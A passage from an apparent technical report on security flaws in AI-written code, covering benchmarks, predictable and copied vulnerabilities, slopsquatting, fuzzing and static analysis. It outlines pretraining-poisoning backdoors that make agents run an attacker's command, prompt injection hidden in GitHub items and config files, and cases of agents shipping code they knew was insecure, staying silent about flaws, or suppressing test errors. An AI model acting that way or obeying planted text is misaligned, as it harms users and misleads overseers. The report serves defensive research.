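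The choice of tasks can change the rate greatly. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (October 2026), Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Sonnet-5.5, wrote working and secure code in 86.7% of sessions on 48 tasks. The model is newer than those Wu and colleagues tested, but Veracode's results suggest that a new generation adds only a few points, which would explain little of the roughly sixty-point difference. Six of the 48 tasks came out insecure in all five sessions, so running the agent again would not have helped with those.

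These figures are best for comparing models, prompts or types of weakness on the same tasks. None of them is an overall rate of vulnerability in AI-written code.

### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues reran four of their agents with one added sentence asking for an implementation that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, Qwen3.8-Max's from 22.0% to 37.6% and GLM-5.3's from 21.3% to 38.2%, with little change in how much of the code worked. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point. So for three of the four agents, a good part of the problem was that the original prompt had not asked for secure code. Most of their code was still insecure, though, and the rates for information exposure and server-side request forgery remained among the lowest; a general reminder does not tell an agent which data to withhold or which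 addresses to refuse.

Other studies found smaller effects. In Kabanov's tests, telling the model to follow security best practice added one to eight points on the tasks set in real projects. For Sonnet-5.5, asking for secure code raised the share of secure programs from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the share that were both secure and working barely changed.

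A prompt can also reduce one kind of security failure while increasing another. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) tested a request for "production-ready" code. Failures caused by security rules the user left unstated fell from 24.2% to 6.1%, but failures caused by an insecure instruction from the user rose from 8.3% to 25.0%. Asking for quality may help an agent fill in missing requirements without making it refuse insecure instructions.

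Kabanov got better results by having the model write a threat model before the code, which raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure to between 43% and 49%. A security review afterwards raised it to between 47% and 56%. The extra steps took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Telling the model to reason harder did not improve security and halved the number of working solutions.

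Lack of knowledge explains only some of the vulnerabilities. Kabanov found cases in which a model's planning notes named the exact defense but its code omitted it. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* reports that in 90 of 434 runs, an agent acknowledged a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. *SecureVibe* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a weaker model, Qwen 3.5 35B, to see which differences in behavior correlated with the difference in security. The correlation with the security gap was 0.65 for attention to the relevant threat while coding, 0.50 while planning, and only 0.19 while testing. Along with Wu and colleagues' finding about turns, this suggests that security depends mostly on how agents design and write the code, and that the tests they write for themselves seldom lead them to fix insecure code.

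### Comparisons with human programmers

The benchmarks can't be used to compare AI with human programmers, because of how their makers chose the tasks. According to a summary of *SUSVIBES*, its tasks are feature requests that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. Most of the Last Secure Code Benchmark comes from published CVEs. The original programmers would therefore score zero on these tasks, and an agent that scores 25% appears to beat them.

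But the tasks were included only because those programmers failed at them, which biases the comparison against the programmers. A fair comparison would pay programmers who had never seen the project or its fix to work from the same specifications in a realistic amount of time. None of these studies reports such a comparison, so the rates do not show whether replacing a human programmer with an agent makes software more or less secure.

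### Counting vulnerabilities in released software

Another approach is to study vulnerabilities that people have already found in real use. The Vibe Security Radar, a project of the Systems Software & Security Lab at Georgia Tech, starts from published security advisories. Where an advisory has a known fix, the researchers use the software's version history to trace the faulty lines back to the commit, or saved change, that introduced them. They then look for traces of an AI tool in that commit. AppSec Labs' *AI wrote the code the CVE is still yours* lists some of these traces, such as a bot's email address, a commit message typical of the tool or a line that credits the tool as co-author.

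By March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had scanned 46,831 advisories and linked 78 CVEs to AI-written code, including 43 of high or critical severity. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

One of them, CVE-2026-22171, resembles the flaw in the unpacking function. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, put a name supplied by an outsider straight into the path of a temporary file, so an attacker could write outside the intended folder. Another OpenClaw flaw, CVE-2026-31990, let an attacker overwrite files elsewhere by placing a link in a folder for the program to follow.

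Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives 0.17%, but this is neither the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes nor the share of AI-written code that is vulnerable. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, says in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the confirmed cases are a lower bound. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and seemed to be largely AI-written, but the lab could confirm only about 20 cases because the developers' commits had lost most traces of the AI tools. Only 24% of the advisories had a fix to trace back from. The method also makes tools that label their code look worse than tools that don't.

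The researchers can't turn the count into a rate without knowing how much AI-written code people had released and how thoroughly anyone had searched it. The rise in early 2026 could reflect more AI-written code, more searching or better detection. Vulnerabilities in a company's private code, such as the archive service, often get no CVE, so they may never appear in the count. The Radar does show that vulnerabilities of the kinds found in benchmarks also reach released software.

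### From benchmark tasks to a whole program

The benchmark rates can overstate or understate the danger of AI-written code. They overstate it for typical code because researchers choose tasks where a serious mistake is possible, while programs contain many functions, such as those that format dates, that rarely give an attacker an opening. Wu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that three-quarters of AI-written code is vulnerable.

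They also understate the danger in code written for the tested tasks, since a pass only means that the attacks in the test suite failed. The code may have flaws other than the known one those attacks target, and even that one may be only partly fixed. For example, the repaired unpacking function without the final slash would pass a test with `../../app/settings.py` and still let customer 42 into customer 420's folder.

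For a whole program, even a low rate adds up. Imagine a program of 200 components. One component in 75 does something risky, and the agent leaves a flaw in three-quarters of the risky ones, so a component picked at random has a 1% chance of a flaw. If *q* is that chance, *n* is the number of components and flaws occur independently, then

> probability of at least one flaw = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n* = 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

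A program with 200 components, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw, has two flaws on average. Halving the rate to 0.5% still leaves a 63% chance of at least one flaw. To lower that chance to 5%, the developer would need a rate of about one flaw in 3,900 components. A better model or prompt that halves the number of flaws is well worth having, but an attacker who can reach every component will probably still find something to exploit.

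The assumption of independence is doubtful. If Wu and colleagues' six models had succeeded or failed independently, one would expect all six to fail on about 107 of the 450 tasks and all six to succeed on almost none. In fact, all six failed on 252 tasks and all six succeeded on 19. Some tasks are harder to get right, and different models get the same ones wrong. Components that do similar jobs are therefore likely to share flaws.

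Suppose the 200 components fall into ten groups of 20, and each group is either entirely sound or has the same flaw throughout. If each group has a 1% chance of being flawed, the probability of at least one flaw in the program drops from 87% to about 10%. The average number of flawed components is still two, because each flaw affects 20 components. An attacker who builds an exploit for one component may be able to reuse it on the other 19, and on other companies' programs if the same model wrote them.

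## Flaws that attackers can predict or plant in AI-written code

An attacker who suspects that a certain AI model wrote the archive service can pay for access to the same model, ask it to write archive services, and study the results to learn what mistakes it tends to make. The owner sees none of this because it doesn't involve the real service. Attackers can seldom find out the same about a particular human programmer.

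The attacker may not need many samples. By the rule of three, a mistake that occurs at rate *p* has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3/*p* programs. If a model makes some mistake in 5% of the programs it writes for a certain kind of request, the attacker needs about 60 requests (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The attacker still has to recognize the mistake, but only once. If finding it and building an exploit costs *c* dollars and *k* products share the flaw, the cost per product is *c*/*k*, so a flaw shared by a thousand small companies may be well worth finding even if attacking just one of them wouldn't cover the cost.

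### How regularly models repeat their mistakes

In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tried this attack on web applications written by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus. They had each model write 125 applications and ran two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, on the code. For each model, they then built a lookup table of which warnings tended to accompany which visible features, such as a login form or a file upload. To attack a new application, they listed its features and looked up the flaws to expect. A visitor could make such a list by clicking around the application, though for consistency the researchers used software to extract it from the code.

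With CodeQL, the table predicted about five types of flaw per application. At least one prediction was right for 69.4% of applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. The tables also worked on kinds of application that the researchers had left out when building them. GPT-5.2's hit rate fell only from 84.0% to 80.9%. About 20 sample applications were enough to build a good table, and the whole study cost $419.

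A hit is much less than a break-in, however. It means that a static analysis tool gives one of the predicted warnings, and some of these, such as a missing limit on repeated requests, seldom let anyone in on their own. Kordonsky and colleagues checked a sample by hand and judged 82% of CodeQL's findings to be genuine insecure patterns. Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) is less encouraging about such tools. Its author generated 20,656 applications, examined a few dozen of the most serious warnings and found only a handful that were real. (Invicti sells tools that test running applications.)

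Specific flaws also recur less reliably than the hit rate suggests. When Kordonsky and colleagues reworded a request, their score for how often the same flaws came back varied by model, from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer. Even so, one correct prediction out of five is enough for an attacker to start with.

All the models share many of these habits. When the researchers used the wrong model's table, the share of flaws they predicted fell by 16.4 percentage points with Semgrep, but it was still about three-quarters of what the right table gave. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) similarly found only three vulnerabilities unique to one of the three models it compared. A company therefore can't expect to avoid the problem by switching models.

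Repetition is clearest in passwords and secret keys. Many web applications sign each user's login token with a secret key so that users cannot alter their tokens. Anyone who knows the key can forge a token that makes them an administrator. Invicti found that each model tends to reuse its own set of keys, and that 1,182 of the applications, nearly 6%, contained the string `supersecretkey`.

Even secrets that look random may be predictable. Irregular, an AI security company, asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 separate conversations and got the same 16-character password 18 times (*Vibe Password Generation*). Password-strength calculators rate such a password at about 100 bits, far too strong to guess, but someone who had asked the model the same question would have had a 36% chance of guessing it on the first try. Irregular also found that coding agents sometimes write passwords like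 this into code when nobody has mentioned passwords.

Passwords written by AI models seem to be rare in public code so far. GitGuardian, which looks for leaked secrets, examined 34 million passwords from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and classified about 28,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, as written by AI models. It set a strict threshold, so it may have missed some.

Researchers have measured enough repetition in AI-written code to make its flaws predictable. It is still conjecture that attackers could use these predictions to break into many companies at once, because none of these studies followed the attack that far. Attackers have already taken some of the steps with package names that AI models invented.

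### Packages that do not exist

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that a tool downloads from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. AI models sometimes name a package that no registry contains, and an attacker can exploit this in an attack called *slopsquatting*:

1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and notes which packages in its answers don't exist.
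2. The attacker registers one of those names and uploads a malicious package under it. Uploading is free, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.
3. A developer asks a similar question, and the model gives the same name.
4. The developer, or a coding agent, runs the command to install the package.
5. The installer finds a package with that name and downloads it, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

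Without the second step, the installation would fail and the developer would look for another package. The attacker turns a harmless error into a vulnerability without changing the model or the developer's code.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 questions to each of five models in April and later checked the packages they named against the live registries. Invented packages made up between 3.63% of package mentions, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 5.02%, for GPT-5.4-mini. Other researchers had put the same questions to 2024 models and found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best result has not improved, since the best commercial model of 2024 had a rate of 3.59%. However, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 has caught up with the commercial models, at 4.80%. Smaller open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time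 Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models.

These figures are for models answering from memory. An agent that looks up packages before naming them may invent far fewer. Churilov also did not test any model released after March 2026.

The attack works only if the same invented name comes up again. The study of the 2024 models reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. In 43% of cases the name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can easily tell which names recur by rerunning the prompts.

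Churilov asked each question only once per model, but found 104 names that all five models had invented. These are under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names, but about 42% of all mentions of invented names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a search on this scale costs about $1,160. The registries' rules block some of the names, including four that only the organization behind another project could register.

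People do install packages with invented names. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes how Bar Lanyado noticed models recommending a nonexistent package, `huggingface-cli`, and published a harmless one under that name in early 2024. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though the count does not show how many came from AI suggestions.

Attackers have been slow to register the names. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of Churilov's 2,282 names, or about 1%. At least one of these packages contained malware, but researchers or defenders may have registered others to reserve the names. Churilov had accidentally left the list of 104 names public for that whole period, and people registered only one of them. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware until the registries removed it.

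### Flaws copied from nearby code

Agents also repeat mistakes from the project they are working on. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* measured this by keeping each task the same and changing only the security of the surrounding code.

In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 small web services in a folder that already held other services. The new service did not depend on the old ones, so an agent could ignore them. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of each old service, and also ran the tasks in an empty folder. They tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Compared with the results in an empty folder, the share of programs that were both working and secure fell by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the old services were insecure and rose by an average of 4.4 points when they were secure.

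The second experiment used 20 tasks from real projects in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let an attacker read or corrupt memory. The researchers deleted the code at the site of a known flaw and had an agent rewrite it. They also edited similar code elsewhere in the project so that it either contained the relevant check or lacked it. They added Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra to the agents, and ran each version of each task five times. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and withstood an input known to trigger the flaw. On average, the success rate was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code lacked the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 91% to 42%.

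The second effect is so much larger partly because the agents had to read the surrounding code to do the task. The researchers also chose tasks for which the project contained closely similar code, so the 35-point effect does not apply to insecure code in general. Neighboring services made little difference when they had only types of flaw that could not occur in the new service. An earlier study, *SoK* (2025), included insecure code in the prompts of six models and found that vulnerabilities increased by only 1.0% to 5.5%, which could have been chance. That is close to the result for web services.

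Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for all five agents in the C and C++ tasks. Telling them not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed it, but in the web services it also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code. The agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, rather than avoiding only the bad parts. With a general reminder about security, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time when the similar code was secure and 68% of the time when it wasn't.

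The agents often had enough knowledge to avoid the flaw. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own vulnerable C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they answered in 76.5% of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere in the project. Few had raised the problem unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about 11.8% of its vulnerable programs, and GPT-6 Astra didn't warn the user about any of its own.

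The researchers worry that each copied flaw will become a model for the next, making a project steadily less secure. Their finding that more insecure neighboring code did more harm fits this worry, but they measured only one round of changes. They also didn't study deliberate attacks, although an attacker who got one flawed function accepted into a project might benefit from the same copying.

### Poisoned data and hostile instructions

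An attacker can also try to influence the model itself, because AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained small models on web text that included 0.1% poisoned documents, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command whenever a certain trigger appeared. The largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with the other.

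Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and they did as well on benchmarks as clean models. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss the problem, as it would the secret token in the login function. The attack worked better on larger models, but the largest had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. The experiment also doesn't show whether poisoning can make a model write subtly vulnerable code, which may be harder to teach than a single fixed command.

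Attackers can more easily plant instructions where an agent will read them while it works, such as in a project's files or bug reports. Models cannot reliably distinguish instructions they should follow from text they should only read. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 145 million GitHub items for text that agents receive but that is invisible on the page. They found 43 attacks in bug reports and proposed code changes, about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed these attacks against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. None succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

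Real attacks of this kind therefore seem rare and mostly ineffective, but a determined attacker can succeed more often. In *Beyond the Payload* (2026), hostile text in a configuration file succeeded in 25% of attempts against OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5 and in 5.6% against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6.

Checking the finished program is not enough to stop these attacks, because an agent that obeys a hostile instruction can leak a password or run a malicious command before it delivers any code. The threat model therefore has to cover both the code and how the agent produces it, including the text the agent reads and the commands and secrets it can use.

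### Checking for shared flaws

When many programs share a flaw, one rule can protect them all. A company could let its agents install packages only from an approved list, which would stop slopsquatting no matter which model invented the package name. *YUL* (2026) describes a less strict check by Bagmar and Saraf, which blocks packages that are nonexistent, misspelled, untrusted or known to be vulnerable. The check stopped 10 of their 11 attack scenarios.

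Checking only that a package exists fails once an attacker registers a name that a model invented. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half the names invented by small models running locally already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, letting models consult a reference source lowered the rate of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, which still leaves many that attackers could exploit.

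Defenders can also sample the model. Before releasing the archive service, its developers could have the same model write it 60 times, look for mistakes that recur and check their own code for each one. When they find a flaw, they should search the rest of the project for similar code and repair that too, before an agent copies it again.

A check that misses a shared flaw misses it in every program that has it. Suppose two reviewers each overlook 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of flaws get past both, but if they overlook the same flaws, 10% do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different AI models tend to make similar mistakes, especially if they are large, accurate or from the same company. A second model's approval is therefore weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's would be, and a verifier needs to measure how often the two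 models miss the same flaws before multiplying their error rates.

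## Testing and fuzzing generated code

Running a program gives evidence that does not depend on a reviewer's opinion of its code. But someone still has to choose the inputs and decide what counts as a failure, and a coding agent that does this can repeat the mistakes it made in the code.

### Three ways to test the archive function

In *example-based testing*, the developer chooses each input and works out the right result. The archive of three photographs is one such input. An archive containing `../../app/settings.py` could be another, but only if the developer thinks to include it.

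In *property-based testing*, the developer states a rule that should hold for every input and describes what the inputs look like. A tool then generates inputs and searches for one that breaks the rule. With Hypothesis, a property-based testing tool for Python, a test of the unpacking function might look like this:

```
@given(archives())
def test_stays_inside(archive):
    before = files_outside(folder)
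    unpack(archive, folder)
    assert files_outside(folder) == before
```

Here `files_outside` records the name and contents of every file on the test machine outside the customer's folder. The developer doesn't need to know what any particular archive should produce, but the test depends heavily on how `archives()` describes the inputs. If it builds file names by choosing each character at random from 100 possibilities, only one name in a million will begin with `../`. If it joins pieces from a list of ten that includes `..`, one name in ten will start by going up a folder. To catch the repaired function that lacks the final slash, the list must also include a piece like `420`. The developer therefore needs to know roughly how attacks work, but not the exact attack.

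*Coverage-guided fuzzing* needs less guidance. The tester supplies a few sample archives and a *harness*, a short program that passes the fuzzer's data to the code under test. The fuzzer then repeats a loop, often thousands of times a second:

1. Pick a saved input and change it at random, for example by altering a byte or copying a block.
2. Run the program on the changed input and record which parts of the code it reaches.
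3. If it reaches new code, save it for further changes.
4. If it triggers an error, report it.

Saving inputs lets the fuzzer get through checks that random inputs would almost never pass. Suppose the unpacking code rejects any file that doesn't begin with four particular bytes. A random file has a one in 4.3 billion chance of passing. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes it run new code, so the fuzzer saves that file and moves on to the next byte. Guessing each byte takes about 256 tries, or roughly 1,000 for all four.

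For the last step, testers usually rely on *sanitizers*. Böhme and Cadar explain in *Fuzzing* (2020) that these insert extra checks into the program. AddressSanitizer, for example, reports when a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, even if the program would otherwise have kept running. It does not detect errors unrelated to memory access, such as a file in the wrong folder.

### What AI-written tests have found

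Writing good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, which is one reason few developers use them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an agent running Claude Opus 4.1 write them instead. For 100 popular Python packages, the agent read the code and documentation, proposed properties, tested them and judged whether each failure was a real bug. It wrote 984 bug reports. The researchers examined 50 and judged 56% valid and 32% worth sending to the software's maintainers. They then had the model score all the reports, and 18 of the 21 top-scoring reports were valid.

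One bug was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library. Its function for drawing random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which that distribution never produces. The agent could detect this without knowing which numbers the function should have returned. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues' *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* reports that the agent's proposed repair was wrong and that the researchers wrote the one NumPy accepted.

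Each report cost $5.56 in computing, or about $10 per valid bug. Checking the reports probably costs more, since experts took an average of an hour per bug to review the high-priority ones.

To limit false alarms, the researchers told the agent to test only properties stated in the code or its documentation. This is a drawback for security because many security rules are unstated. If the unpacking function is documented only as unpacking archives, the agent may never test where it puts the files.

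Agents can also write fuzzing harnesses. In *FuzzAgent* (2026), Lyu, Chen and colleagues had agents set up and run fuzzing for 20 C and C++ libraries, at $3.17 per library. They found 102 new bugs, and maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of them. The agents' harnesses reached 45% more branches (alternative routes through the code) than those in OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service for open-source software. Another system, in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), rewrote a harness for the encryption library OpenSSL to reach 2.64 times as many branches, and OpenSSL adopted the new harness. A fuzzer cannot find bugs in code that its harness never calls, so a better harness can expose flaws in software that people have fuzzed for years.

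A poor fuzzing harness wastes as much time as it saves. *SAFuzz* (2026) warns that generic AI-written harnesses often cause false crashes by giving a function inputs it was never meant to accept.

### Estimating what a campaign has missed

Testers often rely on experience to decide when to stop fuzzing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped certify the security of medical devices. The certification rules didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough, so each security researcher decided.

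In *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), he borrowed a better method from ecologists, who estimate how many species they have missed from the ones they have seen only once. Each test input corresponds to an animal they catch, and each program behavior, such as a path through the code, corresponds to a species. If *f*₁ is the number of behaviors that appeared exactly once in *n* inputs, then

> chance that the next input shows a new behavior ≈ *f*₁/*n*.

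This is because an input would have been new, to someone who had seen all the others, only if none of them showed the same behavior. That is true of *f*₁ of the *n* inputs, so the share that would have been new is *f*₁/*n*.

Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on the image library libjpeg-turbo. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447/63,600,000, or one in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared just once, which lowered the chance to about one in 1.3 million. The program had not crashed, and a first crash would count as a new path, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

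A related formula estimates the number of unseen paths as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. At 12 hours it gave about 1,400, which was far too high. At 24 hours *f*₂ was 42 and the estimate was about 107, which would mean that the fuzzer had found 98% of the total, but the fuzzer found almost 300 more paths by the end of the week.

The formulas assume each behavior keeps the same probability throughout the campaign, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes these probabilities whenever it saves an input. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the simple estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

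Another problem arises when testers count individual pieces of code instead of whole paths. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which four pieces of code have run only once after 99 inputs. The hundredth input enters a long, rarely used part of the program and raises that number to 1,021. The formula divides this by the 100 inputs and gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one piece of code no other input reached. Three of the 100 inputs did, so the estimate is 3%.

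On eight programs, this correction reduced the median error to a fifth when the fuzzer ignored coverage. The results were much worse when the fuzzer used coverage. One existing estimator gave figures at least 100 times too low for every program, while the corrected one was typically about 30 times too high. Anyone who reports such a figure for a coverage-guided campaign should say which estimator produced it and how far off that estimator has been on similar programs.

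### Flaws outside the estimate

Even a perfect estimate would describe only one way of searching. Böhme interprets it as the chance that an attacker with no more resources and no better fuzzer finds something the tester missed. The estimate leaves out flaws that the fuzzer cannot trigger or the sanitizer does not detect. For instance, a fuzzer that uploads one archive at a time will never find a flaw that needs two simultaneous uploads. Flaws that random inputs almost never trigger, like the secret token in the login function, add almost nothing to the estimate.

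In *SWE-Test* (2026), five AI models each spent 12 hours per program looking for inputs that expose bugs. Together they found 13 different bugs, and the best model found seven of them. The five models' individual counts add up to only 18, so at least eight of the 13 bugs were each found by only one model. A company that had tested only with the best model would have missed six bugs that attackers could have found with the others.

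### The rising cost of each new bug

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied what a defender gains by adding machines. They used more than four years of processor time to fuzz almost 300 open-source programs. Most came from OSS-Fuzz and were fuzzed four times each, for six hours per run. Another 25 each contained a known vulnerability and were fuzzed 20 times. The researchers simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times, so a six-hour run on one machine represented 45 minutes on eight. This assumes that machines share every discovery instantly, which makes adding machines look more useful than it is.

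With 512 machines, a fuzzer would find in under a minute the same bugs that one machine found in about six hours. Adding machines was much less effective for finding additional bugs in the same time, because each doubling added only about as many new bugs as the previous one.

This is what the *K*/*t* law predicts. If bugs turn up at the rate *K*/*t* after *t* hours of searching, the total found grows as *K* · ln *t*, so each doubling of *t* adds *K* · ln 2 bugs. Böhme and Falk's results therefore favor a wide spread of difficulties over Anderson's million equally hard bugs. The evidence is less direct for bugs within one program, because the fuzzer used to count bugs stopped at the first crash and the next bug was always in another program. Within single programs, they measured how much new code the fuzzer reached, which mostly grew at the same slow rate or slower. For the network tool Wireshark,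 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google increases its fuzzing from 25,000 machines to 2.5 million and finds five more critical bugs. An attacker with 250 million machines could then expect to find another five. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would have a 15% chance or less of finding a new bug, but that would be right if each hundredfold increase in machines yielded only one bug. If it yields five, each doubling should add about 0.75 bugs.

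Heavy fuzzing is a good defense against an attacker who runs the same fuzzer on far fewer machines, as the earlier formula *K* · *a*/*d* implies, but it may do little against an attacker with a better method.

### Whether AI changes the cost

When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers about their result, several replied that better fuzzers can find a given bug with much less effort. An AI model can use the meaning of two dots in a file path (the parent directory) to write a malicious archive on its first attempt, whereas random changes might take millions of attempts.

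Even if AI makes bugs easier to find, each new bug can still take longer to find than the last. If AI makes every bug 1,000 times easier to find, the total found after *t* hours rises from *K* · ln *t* to *K* · ln(1000*t*), an increase of about 6.9*K* bugs. That could be a great many, but each further doubling of search time still adds only *K* · ln 2. To avoid this slowdown, AI would have to change how difficulty is distributed across bugs, for example by making all path traversal flaws about equally easy to find.

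In AI-guided search, a better method can matter more than a longer search. *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes the approach of Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defense research agency DARPA. The team realized that running a Java fuzzer on more processors would not be enough, because the hardest flaws required structured inputs that random changes couldn't produce, so it combined the fuzzer with AI agents. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the model Sol found 116 bugs for about $4,300, while Grok found 25 for $4,100. Across 84 campaigns, the number of bugs found had almost no correlation with the number of functions the models inspected (−0.04) and a weak correlation with the number of tests they ran (0.29).

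Larger budgets helped less on flaws that break a program's rules without crashing it. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) gave AI agents more than the usual 20 minutes and $5 per attempt on ten such tasks. Eight of 160 attempts succeeded, and five of those finished within the usual limits. Seven tasks remained unsolved. (Model refusals or other blocks stopped 21 attempts.)

The total cost of a successful search doesn't show whether the law holds for AI either. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) reports that OpenAI found 948 flaws in Linux that let a user gain extra privileges, for about $1.2 million. The average was roughly $1,270 per flaw, but the last hundred may have cost far more than the first hundred. To find out, researchers would have to keep the same model searching the same program and record the cost of each new bug. Without such measurements, a defender should expect AI to find many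 more bugs for the same money, but not all of them.

### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

Tests that are easy to produce are of little use if they share the code's mistakes. As Maaz and colleagues point out, a developer who doesn't think to test an unusual case probably didn't consider it when writing the code either. An agent that writes both the code and its tests has the same problem.

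Suppose an agent repairs the unpacking function by requiring each path to begin with `/srv/uploads/42`, then writes a property-based test that checks only for that prefix. The test will pass on a million generated archives, even if one has an entry named `../420/invoice.pdf`. The test at the start of this section would fail on that entry because it checks which files changed and doesn't depend on any assumption about what a safe path looks like.

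Tests can also pass because they check nothing. Maaz and colleagues' agent wrote a test that passed at first because the agent had wrapped it in code that suppressed errors. The agent noticed, removed the wrapper and found a bug. A simple precaution is to put a known flaw back into the code and check that the test fails.

*Hidden tests* make it harder for an agent to fit its code to the tests. Someone who has not seen the code writes them from the requirements, and the agent never sees them. Maaz and colleagues describe a related system in which one model writes the code and another derives properties to test from the problem description. The first model then uses any failures to improve its code. Once it has seen those failures, the tests are no longer hidden, so the developer should keep some in reserve. Hidden tests also don't help if the requirements don't account for attackers.

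The company can also run two *independent implementations* on the same inputs and compare the results. For example, it could compare the agent's function with a mature unpacking library. If one rejects `../420/invoice.pdf` and the other writes the file, at least one is wrong, and a person can find out which. No one needs to know the right answers in advance. But agreement between two AI-written versions is weak evidence that they are correct, because different models often make the same mistakes.

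Developers can check standard functions such as encryption against *test vectors*, which are published inputs with known correct outputs. The agent's assumptions cannot affect these answers, although an agent that has seen them could write code that merely repeats them. Test vectors cover few inputs and usually check only the output, so an encryption function can pass them all and still leak its secret key through its running time. Nobody publishes test vectors for a company's own rules about which customers may write to which folders, so the company has to derive those tests from its threat model.

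## Static analysis and review by AI models

A test shows what a program does on one input. People, static analysis tools and AI models can also reason about untested inputs by examining the code.

### Following untrusted data

Many static analysis tools use *data-flow analysis*, which traces how values move through a program. Their rules list *sources*, where outside data enters, and *sinks*, where that data could do harm. On the original unpacking function, such a tool works like this:

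1. The archive comes from an upload, which is a source, so the tool marks everything in it as untrusted, including `entry.name`.
2. `join` builds `path` from `entry.name`, so the tool marks `path` as untrusted too.
3. `write` uses `path` to decide where to put a file, which makes it a sink. No check came in between, so the tool gives a warning.

The tool needs no example of a malicious name, but it has trouble when the code contains a check. Suppose a developer adds a helper function, `is_inside(path, folder)`. If the tool treats every such helper as correct, it will accept the version without the final slash, which lets customer 42 into customer 420's folder. If it accepts only checks on a built-in list, it will also warn about a correct helper.

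Branches cause similar trouble. A function with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has over a billion paths, so tools usually merge them. Suppose the unpacking function cleans the names in customers' archives but skips this for archives from the company's own software. Where the two branches rejoin, the tool may record only that the name might be unclean, and warn about an attack that no customer can carry out. The tool could drop uncertain warnings or stop tracing after a set number of steps, but then it might miss an unclean name that the service stores in a database and uses an hour later.

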